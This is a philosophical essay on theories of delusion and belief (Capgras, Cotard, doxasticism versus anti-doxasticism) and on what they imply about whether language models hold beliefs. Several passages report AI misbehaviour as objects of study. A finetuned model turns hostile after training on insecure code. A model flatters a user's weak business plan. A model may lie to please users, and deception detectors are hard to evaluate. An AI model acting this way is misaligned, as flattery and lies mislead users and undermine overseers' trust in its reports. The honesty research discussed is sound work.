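# What theories of delusion imply about whether language models have beliefs

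## Delusions, beliefs and the outputs of language models

A delusion is a clinically significant conviction that a person reports sincerely and keeps despite strong evidence against it. Psychiatrists usually class delusions as beliefs. Several philosophers disagree, because people with delusions often fail to reason and act as believers ordinarily would. Their dispute has produced a detailed literature on what a mental state must do to count as a belief, which bears on the newer question of whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, believe any of the sentences they produce. Researchers who study honesty in these systems need some answer to this question, since on most definitions a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false.

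### Capgras, Cotard and the diagnostic manual

A person with Capgras delusion maintains that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a spouse or relative. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people with Capgras lack the emotional response that someone close to them would normally produce, and many researchers think this absence helps explain the delusion. For example, a woman sees a man who looks exactly like her father, feels none of what she has always felt on seeing her father, and concludes that the man is someone else.

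Cotard delusion is the conviction that one is dead or has no body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes a case report on a patient, LU, who insisted that she had died two weeks earlier, around the time she entered hospital. She wept as she said it and was anxious to learn whether the hospital was heaven. When the clinicians asked how she had died, she said she did not know, but that she had come in with flu and had perhaps died of that. Although she was sitting in a hospital answering questions, LU drew conclusions from her supposed death and looked for a cause that fitted the dates.

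The glossary of the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a false belief, "based on incorrect inference about external reality", that a person keeps despite nearly everyone else's opinion and obvious proof to the contrary. It excludes beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. The manual's chapter on psychotic disorders drops the requirement of falsity and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

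Critics have objected to nearly every clause of the glossary definition. A delusion can be true, as when a man has a delusion that his wife is unfaithful and she is. The delusion that one has no bodily organs does not concern external reality and may not rest on inference. Some delusions are unfalsifiable in practice, so it is unclear what would count as proof against them. The exemption for culture rules out delusions that a whole group shares, and the manual gives no theoretical reason for this. The definition also gives little weight to distress and disrupted functioning, although these do much to distinguish delusions from the stubborn, ill-founded beliefs of healthy people.

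The psychologist Max Coltheart raised most of these points in a list of five questions. The most fundamental is whether delusions have to be beliefs, or whether they might be imaginings that the imaginer mistakes for beliefs. The manual defines delusions as beliefs, so anyone who wants to leave the question open needs a different description, which is the reason for speaking of a sincerely reported conviction. The word "conviction" still slightly suggests belief, but it can be read as describing how the person speaks and feels.

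Delusions also differ in how many topics they cover. A monothematic delusion concerns a single topic, and the person may have no other unusual convictions. The Capgras and Cotard delusions are usually monothematic. A polythematic delusion covers several connected topics, as when someone holds that hostile aliens control her actions and are taking over other people's bodies. Delusions are also either circumscribed or elaborated, depending on how much they affect the rest of the person's thought and conduct. A man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife, but shows no concern for her and never looks for her, has a circumscribed delusion. A woman who says the same of her husband and comes to suspect that the impostor means to harm her has an elaborated one. Monothematic delusions tend to be circumscribed and polythematic ones elaborated.

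The philosophical debate has concentrated on monothematic delusions. López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro argue in *What are delusions?* that this is because these delusions are often so cut off from the person's other mental states and actions that they look least like beliefs. The best-known examples are therefore among those that most favour sceptics, who doubt that delusions are beliefs. Polythematic delusions, which are more common in schizophrenia, might support a different conclusion.

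### Four accounts of belief

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true, without implying faith or doubt. In this sense, people believe that they have heads and that a mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what it is to take something to be true, and four accounts dominate the discussion.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects, just as a hard drive counts as a hard drive because of what it does in a computer, however it is built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four causal relations that functionalists often treat as characteristic of belief. Reflecting on premises tends to cause belief in what plainly follows from them. Looking at a red shirt in good light tends to cause the belief that it is red. Wanting an outcome and believing that an action would bring it about tends to cause an intention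 to take that action. Believing something tends to cause the believer to say it when conditions favour candour.

Dispositionalists look only at the effects. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. To believe this is to be disposed to go to the fridge if one wants a beer, to feel surprise on finding none, and to fit the rest of the stereotype of someone with that belief. The dispositions need not show in behaviour. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong would have kept quiet, but on Schwitzgebel's kind of dispositionalism his private disapproval counts towards the belief as much as what he might have said in a freer country.

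Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs that best explain and predict its behaviour as broadly rational. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, contrasted this way of predicting behaviour with predicting it from a system's physics or design. If a neighbour boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on food, we can explain all these actions by her belief that a hurricane is coming, whereas physics gives no practical way of seeing what they have in common. Dennett accepted that a good enough chess computer would have beliefs by this standard. He also accepted that two incompatible interpretations might sometimes fit equally well, in which case there is no further fact about which one is correct.

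On the remaining account, a belief is a stored representation. For example, someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, their mind keeps a record of it, and days later a video about molluscs reminds them of it. Jerry Fodor thought that such records were sentences in an inner "language of thought". To count as a belief, a record must also be available for inference and planning, so most defenders of this account borrow something from the functionalists.

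The accounts therefore overlap, and a coarser division is often more useful. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) separates "deep" theories, on which beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour, from "shallow" ones, on which they are dispositional features of the whole system, comparable to character traits. Frankish adopts a shallow theory for language models because it requires no particular internal structure and he wants to give them the benefit of the doubt.

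### The argument and its reverse

Those who deny that delusions are beliefs hold a view known as anti-doxasticism, and their opponents hold doxasticism (from the Greek *doxa*, opinion). López-Silva and colleagues find two main anti-doxastic arguments in the literature. One starts from interpretationism: a belief must meet at least some standards of rationality, some delusions fail to meet them, so those delusions are not beliefs. The other starts from functionalism and puts the typical causes and effects of belief where the first has standards of rationality. Both have this form:

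1. Belief requires X.
2. Delusions lack X.
3. Therefore delusions are not beliefs.

The three main tests for belief in the literature are whether a state responds to evidence, whether it guides action, and whether it is integrated with the person's other beliefs.

The argument is valid. So is this one:

1. Delusions are beliefs.
2. Delusions lack X.
3. Therefore belief does not require X.

Both arguments use the premise that delusions lack X. If they do, then either belief does not require X or delusions are not beliefs. Logic alone does not settle which, so the choice needs independent support.

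Doxasticists point out that patients usually present their delusions as beliefs. When a clinician asked one man whether he really believed what he was reporting, he replied, "Of course! I'm not inventing it!" Superstitions and prejudices support the doxasticist view more strongly. They too resist evidence and fit poorly with the rest of what a person thinks, yet hardly anyone denies that they are beliefs. If they lack a feature, then belief does not require that feature, whether or not delusions are beliefs. Anti-doxasticists can reply that if this reasoning loosens the requirements enough, the word "belief" no longer picks out anything worth studying.

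Every argument of this kind thus makes a conceptual claim, that belief requires X, and an empirical claim, that X is missing. X has to mean the same thing in both, but its meaning can easily shift. Suppose X is responsiveness to evidence. If that means actually changing one's mind when evidence arrives, delusions clearly lack it, but so do many ordinary beliefs, and the conceptual claim looks false. If it means having the capacity to change one's mind, the conceptual claim is more plausible, but the empirical claim now requires proof that patients lack the capacity, which is much harder to show than that they don't change their minds. The empirical claim is also supported only for the kinds of cases studied. Findings about a circumscribed Capgras delusion that guides no action may not apply at all to a delusion of persecution that governs someone's whole day.

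### How a language model produces text

The same form of argument applies to language models, with "delusions" replaced by "the outputs of models". Judging the empirical half of the argument requires knowing roughly what happens inside a model.

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. In the notation of Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, it computes

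P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁).

Given "To be or not to", the model should assign a high probability to "be". Software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, building the whole answer one token at a time.

The computation depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that fix how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The context is all the text in front of the model, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. As the network processes the context, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers at each layer. The activations change with the text, but the weights stay the same across conversations. A fact in the weights is therefore available in every conversation, unlike a fact that a user has just typed,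 which is available only in that one.

Researchers can partly read the structure in a network's activations. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector, and revises it layer by layer. Certain directions in the space of these vectors, called features, correspond to recognisable contents. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of "Michael Jordan plays". A mechanism called attention carries the "Michael" feature forward to the position of "Jordan". Other layers combine the two and retrieve a feature for playing basketball from the weights. Attention then carries that feature to the last word, where it raises the probability of "basketball". In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate attention links to earlier positions.

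Developers set the weights in two stages. Pretraining adjusts them to predict the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Finetuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, first to teach it the format of conversation and then to make it favour answers that human raters prefer. A training objective explains how a system came to be as it is, but leaves open what the system does to meet that objective. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system built by predicting tokens does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot believe anything.

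### Model, instance and character

Three candidates recur for what has the beliefs, if there are any. The *model* is the trained weights. An *instance* is those weights running on one text, typically a single conversation. A *character* is the persona the text presents, such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots offer by default.

How consistent the answers are depends on whether we ascribe them to the model, to an instance of it or to a character. With the right prompts, the same weights will produce the answers of a knowledgeable physician or of a paranoid conspiracy theorist, so anyone who ascribes all of these answers to the model will find many contradictions. Answers within a single conversation are more consistent, though a user can sometimes push an instance into a sudden change of character. Characters may be more stable than models or instances. Beckmann and Butlin describe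 an experiment in which researchers finetuned a model on insecure computer code and found that it then expressed hostility to humans on unrelated topics. Beckmann and Butlin think the finetuning shifted the model towards an "evil" persona that was already latent in its weights.

Philosophers have defended several of the options. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the thread of the conversation. He credits that entity with "quasi-beliefs", a term meant to leave open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Jonathan Birch holds that there is no lasting character to talk to, since one step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only a transcript passing between them. He compares this to telling a patient who sees a new doctor at every visit that they are all the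 same doctor because they share the notes. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that copies of one model are exact functional duplicates, which two doctors never are. They also argue that characters do have beliefs, and that user and model sustain these characters jointly, much as players do in a role-playing game. The reply about duplicates seems right for copies of one model, but it does not cover a conversation that switches between different models, where their only answer to Birch is the joint account.

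*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This makes it hard in practice for experimenters to interpret an answer that changes after a new prompt. The model may have changed its belief, adopted a new role or tried to mislead, and experimenters often can't tell which from the answer alone.

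### One disputed state, or a disputed believer

Both sides of the debate about delusions agree that a man with Capgras delusion has thousands of ordinary beliefs, such as that he is married, that the woman in his kitchen looks like his wife, and that kettles boil water. They disagree about whether his delusion that she is an impostor is also a belief. The debate about language models is about whether they have any beliefs at all.

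Views on this vary widely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning depends on intentions that models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that produces "Paris is the capital of France" has not said anything, so there is no assertion that could be sincere or insincere. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends nearly the opposite conclusion for language agents, which are language models equipped with components such as a memory. It argues that many of the leading theories of belief allow such agents to have beliefs, and that the agents even satisfy Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language. It concedes that functionalists who require a psychology structured like a human's may deny that these agents have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein take an intermediate position. They find good evidence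 that models represent the world, but consider the evidence on whether models have the dispositions to act that belief requires "not decisive".

Some of the newest evidence favours the view that language models have beliefs, at least by the interpretationist's standard. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all of a model's answers about a given case reflected a single degree of belief between 0 and 1, which they estimated from some of the answers and used to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right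 order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

This counts against the view that a capable model's answers are unrelated reactions to wording. How much more it shows depends on one's theory of belief. It provides much of what interpretationism requires for belief, though only on a narrow range of yes-or-no problems. Someone who thinks belief requires a stored representation learns little from it, because it reveals little about the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is correct, and they do not settle whose belief the number measures. But they found that the number shifted as a model reasoned through a case, which is a reason to distinguish the instance from the model.

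A failed test of belief is harder to interpret in a model than in a patient. If a patient gives up his opinion about the weather when he looks out of the window, but keeps his opinion about his wife whatever anyone shows him, a clinician can learn something about the delusion from the contrast, because the same person was reasoning both times. When a model's output fails the same test, the model may believe other things but not this one, it may believe nothing, or the experimenter may have questioned one character and drawn conclusions about the weights. Frankish's point that beliefs come in packages adds to the difficulty, because an interpreter can rarely test one belief without assuming others. For example, believing that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help.

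The reversed argument also has a problem. It needs the premise that delusions are beliefs, which doxasticists can support by pointing to a person who plainly has beliefs and reports the delusion in the same way as the others. The corresponding premise for models, that their outputs express beliefs, is what is in dispute. So if delusions do show that belief can survive without X, lacking X doesn't rule out a model's having beliefs, but it doesn't establish that the model has them either. A thermostat also lacks most of what philosophers have proposed as X, and that doesn't make it a believer.

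Researchers can recover part of the missing comparison by comparing one of a model's outputs with its others. Experiments can show whether a model handles a doubtful claim the way it handles "Paris is the capital of France", even while philosophers disagree about whether the model believes anything about Paris.

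## The view that delusions are beliefs

LA-O, a patient with anosognosia (the denial of one's own illness), insisted that her left hand was not hers. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, use her case to show why doxasticism is the natural view to start from. LA-O's assertion is sincere, and people don't usually assert sincerely what they merely imagine. If a clinician asked whether she believed it, she would say yes. Psychiatrists, who know their patients well, also generally describe delusions as beliefs. And if LA-O were only imagining this, it is hard to see why her state would be pathological, because healthy people can imagine far stranger things.

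Doxasticism also helps distinguish delusions from symptoms that resemble them. Hallucinations are perceptual states, whereas delusions, on this view, are beliefs. People with jargon aphasia also produce bizarre sentences, but because of a language impairment, which LA-O does not have. People with obsessive thoughts about germs are usually more aware that their thoughts are strange, which suggests that they don't believe they are contaminated. These distinctions don't prove doxasticism, since patients and psychiatrists can both be wrong, but they mean that anti-doxasticists need an argument strong enough to overturn the obvious description of delusions as beliefs.

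### Explaining what patients do

Belief also explains some of what patients do. One man was convinced that he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds. Another man, whose skin looked scaly, concluded that a lizard was inside him and injured himself trying to remove it with a knife. We can explain the shooting in the ordinary way, by the first man's belief that the head was there and his desire to be rid of it. If he had only imagined the head, we would also need to explain why he fired a real gun at it.

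Many patients do much less than this, though a short case summary can make them look more passive than they were. Miyazono and Bortolotti mention a man with Capgras delusion who treated his wife's "double" gently and affectionately, which seems to show that his delusion had no influence on him. Noordhof's *Delusion and Doxasticism* adds that the man questioned the "double" about their shared past, once left the house to look for his real wife, and urged the "double" to come with him to the police station to report his wife missing.

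Cases like these do not show that every delusion is a belief, and few doxasticists claim that all are. Noordhof defends "weak doxasticism", which allows that some delusions may involve a different kind of state. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie's *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (2005) allows the same.

### Bortolotti's argument from idealised standards

Anti-doxasticists can accept that the man with the gun had a belief and still say that many other delusions lack what belief requires. Lisa Bortolotti replies in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010) that these requirements are too strict. They describe an ideally rational believer, and actual people regularly fall short of them. Superstitious people keep convictions that have little evidence behind them. Studies of cognitive dissonance show that people's beliefs often conflict. Hypocrites profess moral principles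 that they do not live by. We still normally count superstitious, religious and moral convictions as beliefs, so belief cannot require a proper response to evidence, coherence with other beliefs or consistent action.

The conclusion only removes a reason for denying that LA-O believes what she says. The reason for thinking that she does believe it comes from her sincerity, her own account of her state and her behaviour.

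Some anti-doxasticists deny that all these convictions are beliefs. Neil Van Leeuwen holds that religious convictions are not ordinary beliefs, and Anna Ichino extends a similar view to superstitions. Noordhof thinks this leads to an impasse, because each side can classify the disputed examples to suit its own view. He tries to break the impasse by asking what we want the word "belief" for. We seem to use it for the most general kind of state about the world that people act on, and anyone who restricts it to states that behave as ordinary beliefs do needs to justify making it less general.

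Miyazono and Bortolotti add an argument from continuity. Healthy people keep defending cognitive illusions after experimenters have told them that they are mistaken. Scientists who are strongly committed to a theory sometimes meet each new objection with another ad hoc modification. On this view, delusions are at the far end of a range that includes all of us. This makes it harder to draw a sharp line between delusions and stubborn beliefs, but it does not establish that everything in the range is a belief, because a range can pass gradually from beliefs to states that are not beliefs.

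Bortolotti still sets some minimum conditions for belief. A belief must have some inferential relations with the person's other mental states, be somewhat sensitive to evidence and have some effect on behaviour. The person must also be able to report it and defend it with reasons to some extent. Noordhof objects that these conditions are too vague for us to know when we may ascribe a belief.

### Excusing conditions

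Bayne and Pacherie's defence lets doxasticists keep a more demanding conception of belief. They point out that, on a functional theory, the role of a belief is what it tends to do in standard circumstances. An excusing condition prevents the usual effects without removing the belief. In an example of Noordhof's, someone believes that Isabel is untrustworthy and will betray his secrets, yet in the charm of the moment he confides in her. He still believes that she is untrustworthy but isn't attending to that belief.

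Noordhof develops this into a theory of what belief is. He argues that the central part of its role is motivational, since beliefs combine with desires to produce actions and also give rise to emotions. Imagination can sometimes do this too. Children pretending to be elephants may "suck up" water through an arm and spray a friend, because they want to spray him and imagine that they have a trunk. But the imagined trunk stops affecting what they do when the game ends, and even during a game children are surprised if someone really eats the playdough pie. Noordhof therefore defines belief as the *most* context-insensitive state that has this motivational role. A belief need not play the role in every context. A man who believes that a gun is unloaded may still refuse £5 to point it at his head and pull the trigger, since he could be wrong and the mistake could kill him.

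This definition does not require beliefs to respond properly to evidence, so the stubbornness of delusions does not count against their being beliefs. Noordhof looks for conditions that would excuse failures of integration and action. A woman with Capgras delusion still hears her husband's familiar voice, and relatives and doctors keep telling her that he is her husband. Even if she rejects all this, it may distract her from worrying about where her real husband is. She also has a motive not to think the matter through, because the consequences would disrupt most of her life.

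Schwitzgebel objects that a state is not a belief merely because states of its type usually play the role of belief in other people: "That state has to actually play that functional role, for you." Noordhof replies that this overlooks the difference between a state that has only part of the role of belief even in standard circumstances and a state that has the whole role but belongs to someone who is never in standard circumstances. The distinction is sound, but a belief that never shows itself is hard to tell from no belief at all, so we need evidence for the excusing conditions besides the patient's failure to act like a believer, which they are meant to explain. Clinicians can often provide it, because they can establish that a patient is depressed or has abnormal experiences without assuming anything about whether the delusion is a belief.

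### Malfunctioning beliefs

Miyazono and Bortolotti suggest that we might identify beliefs by what they are for, as we do kidneys. A kidney that filters nothing is still a kidney. Miyazono develops this idea further in his book *Delusions and Beliefs* (2019). They take a first sketch of the function of belief from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who compared a belief to a map by which we steer. If beliefs are for representing the world accurately and guiding action, a delusion that does neither could be a malfunctioning belief. This account doesn't need excusing conditions, because a malfunctioning belief can lack even the power to do what beliefs normally do.

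Natural selection cannot have favoured the specific belief that one's wife is an impostor, so the functions must belong to the mechanisms that produce and use beliefs. A delusion has the function of a belief if the mechanisms that produce and use ordinary beliefs also produce and use the delusion, whether or not they are working properly. Whether they do is partly an empirical question. Miyazono and Bortolotti think it very likely that the same mechanism produces both, because delusions, like many ordinary beliefs, appear to be responses to experience. In people with Capgras delusion, the skin's electrical response to faces is weak and does not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces. According to the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur, abnormal dopamine transmission in schizophrenia makes trivial events seem important, and patients form delusions as they try to make sense of this.

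Noordhof raises two possibilities that defenders of the malfunction view have to rule out. A faulty belief-producing mechanism might produce something other than a faulty belief, much as a faulty printer may produce crumpled paper rather than a badly printed letter. Or the faulty mechanism might be one for imagining, whose faulty products happen to resemble beliefs.

### Beliefs of an unexpected kind

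Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, argues that doxasticists have had too narrow an idea of what leads people to believe things. Following Susanna Rinard, he holds that practical and emotional considerations can motivate belief, just as evidence can. In one of Rinard's cases, a man with a mysterious illness has a 25% chance of surviving, which rises to 45% if he believes he will survive. Dutta would call this belief adaptive, because it benefits the believer even though it goes against the evidence. In his view, delusions also go against the evidence, but they are maladaptive, meaning they do the believer more harm than good. Counter-evidence has little effect on delusions because considerations other than evidence motivate them and people hold them with great conviction.

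That leaves cases like the patient who said that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, then went out to a kiosk to buy an ice cream. Dutta explains such cases by proposing that beliefs fall into two functional compartments. An explicit belief disposes people to endorse a claim and defend it in argument, and an implicit one disposes them to treat it as true when they act without reflecting. The patient believes explicitly that the agents are waiting for him and implicitly that they are not. Dutta compares him to a professor who argues sincerely that women are as intelligent as men but grades women's papers more harshly.

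Dutta thinks this improves on Bortolotti's suggestion that illness can reduce a patient's motivation to act on a delusion. Low motivation might explain why a man who says he is the Pope doesn't act like one, but not why he helps to manure the fields. However, Dutta's explicit beliefs closely resemble what some anti-doxasticists call acceptances, so part of the disagreement may be about which of the two dispositions should be called "belief".

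A further proposal, which goes back to Spinoza, is that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and rejecting it takes an extra step. The usual view is that people understand an idea first and then decide whether to accept it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues revived Spinoza's theory in the 1990s. In their experiments, interrupting people made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. Later researchers have disputed how general the effect is. If the theory is right, delusions need no special process to become beliefs. An abnormal experience suggests a strange idea, and the patient fails to reject it. But everyone who understands the sentence "my wife is an impostor" would then believe it for a moment, so the theory still has to explain why only some people go on believing it.

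### The parallel argument for models

Language models also make mistakes that seem incompatible with believing anything. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, report that they asked ChatGPT about the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It gave them a detailed story about a man who had walked across at low tide. When they then asked whether it was possible to cross the Channel on foot, it explained that it was not. Critics take such episodes to show that the model had no view about the Channel in the first place. Cappelen and Dever reply that people behave like this too, and their reply has much the same structure as Bortolotti's argument:

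1. People have beliefs, although they are often inconsistent, careless and unresponsive to evidence.
2. So these failings are compatible with having beliefs.
3. Models have failings of the same sort.
4. So these failings do not by themselves show that models lack beliefs.

If delusions are beliefs, then even extreme irrationality is compatible with belief, which strengthens the second step. Cappelen and Dever do not go that far. They say that people with schizophrenia or dementia keep the capacity for thought, but allow in a footnote that there may be no thought or belief during the worst periods.

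Critics are more likely to attack the third step, arguing that models make more mistakes than people do, or worse or stranger ones. On the number of mistakes, Cappelen and Dever suggest that the fair comparison is with an eight-year-old, who contradicts himself and makes things up but certainly has beliefs. Some early models did fall below that standard. In one study, a version of GPT-3 produced workable plans for 1% of simple block-stacking puzzles, while people managed 78%. Cappelen and Dever point out that later models did better, and that anyone can raise or lower a failure rate by choosing different tasks.

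They look for an explanation of some of the more extreme mistakes that leaves the underlying ability intact. They gave ChatGPT the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, but said that the boat could hold everything at once. It gave the usual solution with several trips. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat at once. They suggest that in the Channel story, the model may have had a compulsion to answer any question, even one with no correct answer.

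These are in effect excusing conditions, and they need the same kind of independent support. There is some support in the case of the puzzle, where a reminder to pay attention was enough to produce the right answer, but the compulsion to answer is so far only a conjecture.

Cappelen and Dever argue that whether a mistake is strange depends on what is normal for the system. People who look at the inside of a hollow mask see a face that bulges outwards, because human vision developed in a world where most objects are convex, but nobody concludes that these people cannot see. A model's training may likewise give it its own standard of normal circumstances, so that a task that is easy for people is abnormal for the model. This is a reasonable point, but it weakens the comparison with people. The more a model's normal circumstances differ from ours, the less reason there is to think that its failings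 are of the same sort as ours, which the third step requires them to be.

### Positive reasons for attributing belief

Even if the parity argument succeeds, it leaves open whether models have beliefs. The case for saying that LA-O believed her delusion rested on more than the removal of an objection, and the additional support does not carry over easily to models. We cannot start by assuming that a model is sincere, because to assert something sincerely is to believe it. A model's statements about its own beliefs may reflect how people write about theirs. The experts who know models best also disagree about how to describe them, whereas psychiatrists mostly agree about how to describe delusions.

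Cappelen and Dever think that a positive reason to attribute beliefs to ChatGPT is easy to observe. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they argue, it understands the question and answers it. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. From steps like these, they conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They say that their argument does not depend on functionalism or any other theory of mind, just as we need no theory to see that a friend has answered a question.

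The argument depends mainly on the word "answers". A pocket calculator answers questions in a weak sense, but no one infers that it knows arithmetic. Critics will deny that observation alone can show that ChatGPT answers questions in the stronger sense, which implies knowledge. Cappelen and Dever maintain that people who say ChatGPT answers their questions are speaking literally. They also exclude simpler systems such as ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, because its abilities were too narrow and inflexible. But people can speak literally and still be mistaken, and theories of belief are relevant to the point about flexibility.

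In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein begin with those theories and check whether language models meet their conditions. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. The researchers who trained it then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square's state, the model's predictions changed accordingly, so the model was using this information to choose moves. Other researchers found some contrary evidence that the model may use thousands of separate rules of thumb to get from the board to a move. Even so, these results are much better evidence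 of representation than fluent answers alone.

A representation must also guide action to count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein consider coding agents, language models with access to tools such as code editors. These agents split a large task into smaller ones, write programs, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. We naturally say that such an agent believes a certain file has a bug and wants to fix it. But the user supplies its goals, it often starts each session with no memory of the last, and its training may have given it a mix of tendencies rather than a unified set of desires.

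Goldstein and Levinstein think that the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs may be how easily a change of wording changes a model's behavior. One of their suggestions is to ascribe beliefs to each instance separately. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its shifting answers are lies. The second suggestion would matter greatly to research on honesty, but it needs evidence of the model's beliefs other than what it says, because otherwise any contradiction could be counted as a lie.

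The continuity argument is also harder to make for models, since they have no undisputed beliefs to compare with the doubtful ones. The same lack makes it hard to extend David Lewis's theory of pain to them. Lewis held that a man can be in pain without any of the usual effects if he is in a type of physical state that normally has those effects in his population. Miyazono and Bortolotti note that one could say the same about belief. A delusion might then be a belief because the same type of state guides action in most people. For a model, the population would have to consist of undisputed believers with the same type of internal state. People don't have a model's internal states, and whether copies of the model have beliefs is just as disputed.

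### What a model's states are for

The malfunction view may look more promising, because developers know far more about how they trained a model than anyone knows about the evolution of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of selection. It retains the weights that reduce the model's errors, so the function of those weights is whatever they did to reduce those errors. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think it matters that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random.

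Different stages of training, however, suggest different functions for a model's internal states. Pretraining selects for predicting text. Accurate representation often helps, since a physics textbook is easier to predict with some grasp of physics. But the text also includes horoscopes and propaganda, and a model that continues a horoscope with a falsehood may be predicting it well. Finetuning on human ratings selects for answers that people approve of. Suppose that a user asks whether his weak business plan is brilliant and the model says that it is. The states behind this answer have malfunctioned if their function is to represent the world, but not if it is to win approval. Training on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers favours accuracy again, at least in those subjects.

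Dutta describes beliefs with non-evidential motives, and distinguishes what motivates a belief from what merely causes it. When a driver sees a police officer and brakes, pressing the brake causes the car to slow, but the driver's motive is to avoid a ticket. Training on approval is certainly a cause of the model's flattering answer. But comparing that answer to a motivated belief assumes that the model also had a motive, and therefore that it has the kind of psychology whose existence is in question.

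The problem also arises in a milder form for human beliefs. Miyazono and Bortolotti acknowledge that the value of some beliefs may have little to do with accuracy. But people may well have different mechanisms for believing and for imagining, so it makes sense to ask which of them produced a delusion. A language model uses the same weights to give medical advice, write a short story and play a liar in a game. If an output expressed a belief whenever it came from the same mechanism as a true answer, the short story would express beliefs too. To apply the malfunction view to models, researchers would have to find a more specific mechanism inside the network, show that training selected it for tracking the truth, and show that it contributed to the output they were studying.

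## The view that delusions are imagined, accepted or merely uttered

Anti-doxasticists, who deny that delusions are beliefs, have a stronger case if they can say what delusions are instead. Gregory Currie thinks they are imaginings, and Andy Egan thinks they are something between imagining and believing. Keith Frankish and Richard Dub think they are acceptances, which are claims that a person adopts as premises. Lynn Stephens and George Graham locate the delusion in an attitude the person takes toward their own thoughts. The psychiatrist Germán Berrios thinks a patient's report of a delusion expresses no mental state.

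Noordhof says in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* that a proposal of this kind must explain the odd features of a delusion more naturally than calling it a belief with excusing conditions would. Someone in the proposed state must also still intuitively count as having a delusion.

### Imaginings mistaken for beliefs

Currie, in work partly written with Jon Jureidini and Ian Ravenscroft, argues that a delusion is something the patient imagines without noticing that she is producing it herself. It seems to her to come from the world, so she mistakes it for a belief. In ordinary imagining, someone who pictures herself on a beach still believes she is in her office. That belief stays in the background until she needs it, and she feels no pressure to reconcile it with the beach. She can imagine the beach whatever the evidence, and she doesn't act on it by taking off her shoes.

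If delusions are imagined rather than believed, that would explain why they fit so badly with the rest of what a person thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Currie and Jureidini's remark that delusions "fail, sometimes spectacularly, to be integrated with what the subject really does believe". The view would also explain double bookkeeping, in which people sincerely assert a delusion while living largely as if it were false. The blog post *Imagination and delusion* describes this explanation as the view's main attraction. If a man only imagines that a replica has replaced his wife, his lack of concern for her is no stranger than a filmgoer staying seated when the monster appears. Currie can also accept that the man is sincere, because the man thinks he believes she has been replaced.

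However, the patient's mistake about her own state creates a new puzzle. Suppose a woman imagines that her husband is an impostor, mistakes this imagining for a belief, and also knows that she believes he is her husband. As far as she can tell, she has two contradictory beliefs. Noordhof asks why she doesn't try to resolve the contradiction. Currie can't explain this by saying that one of the two is only an imagining, because the woman doesn't know that it is. If he replies that something distracts her, doxasticists can say the same about a woman who really has both beliefs.

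Some patients do notice such conflicts. *Delusions and Everyday Life* quotes a description of a man who was certain that his brain was dead. He acknowledged that his ability to see, think and remember proved that his mind was alive, and he could not explain how both could be true.

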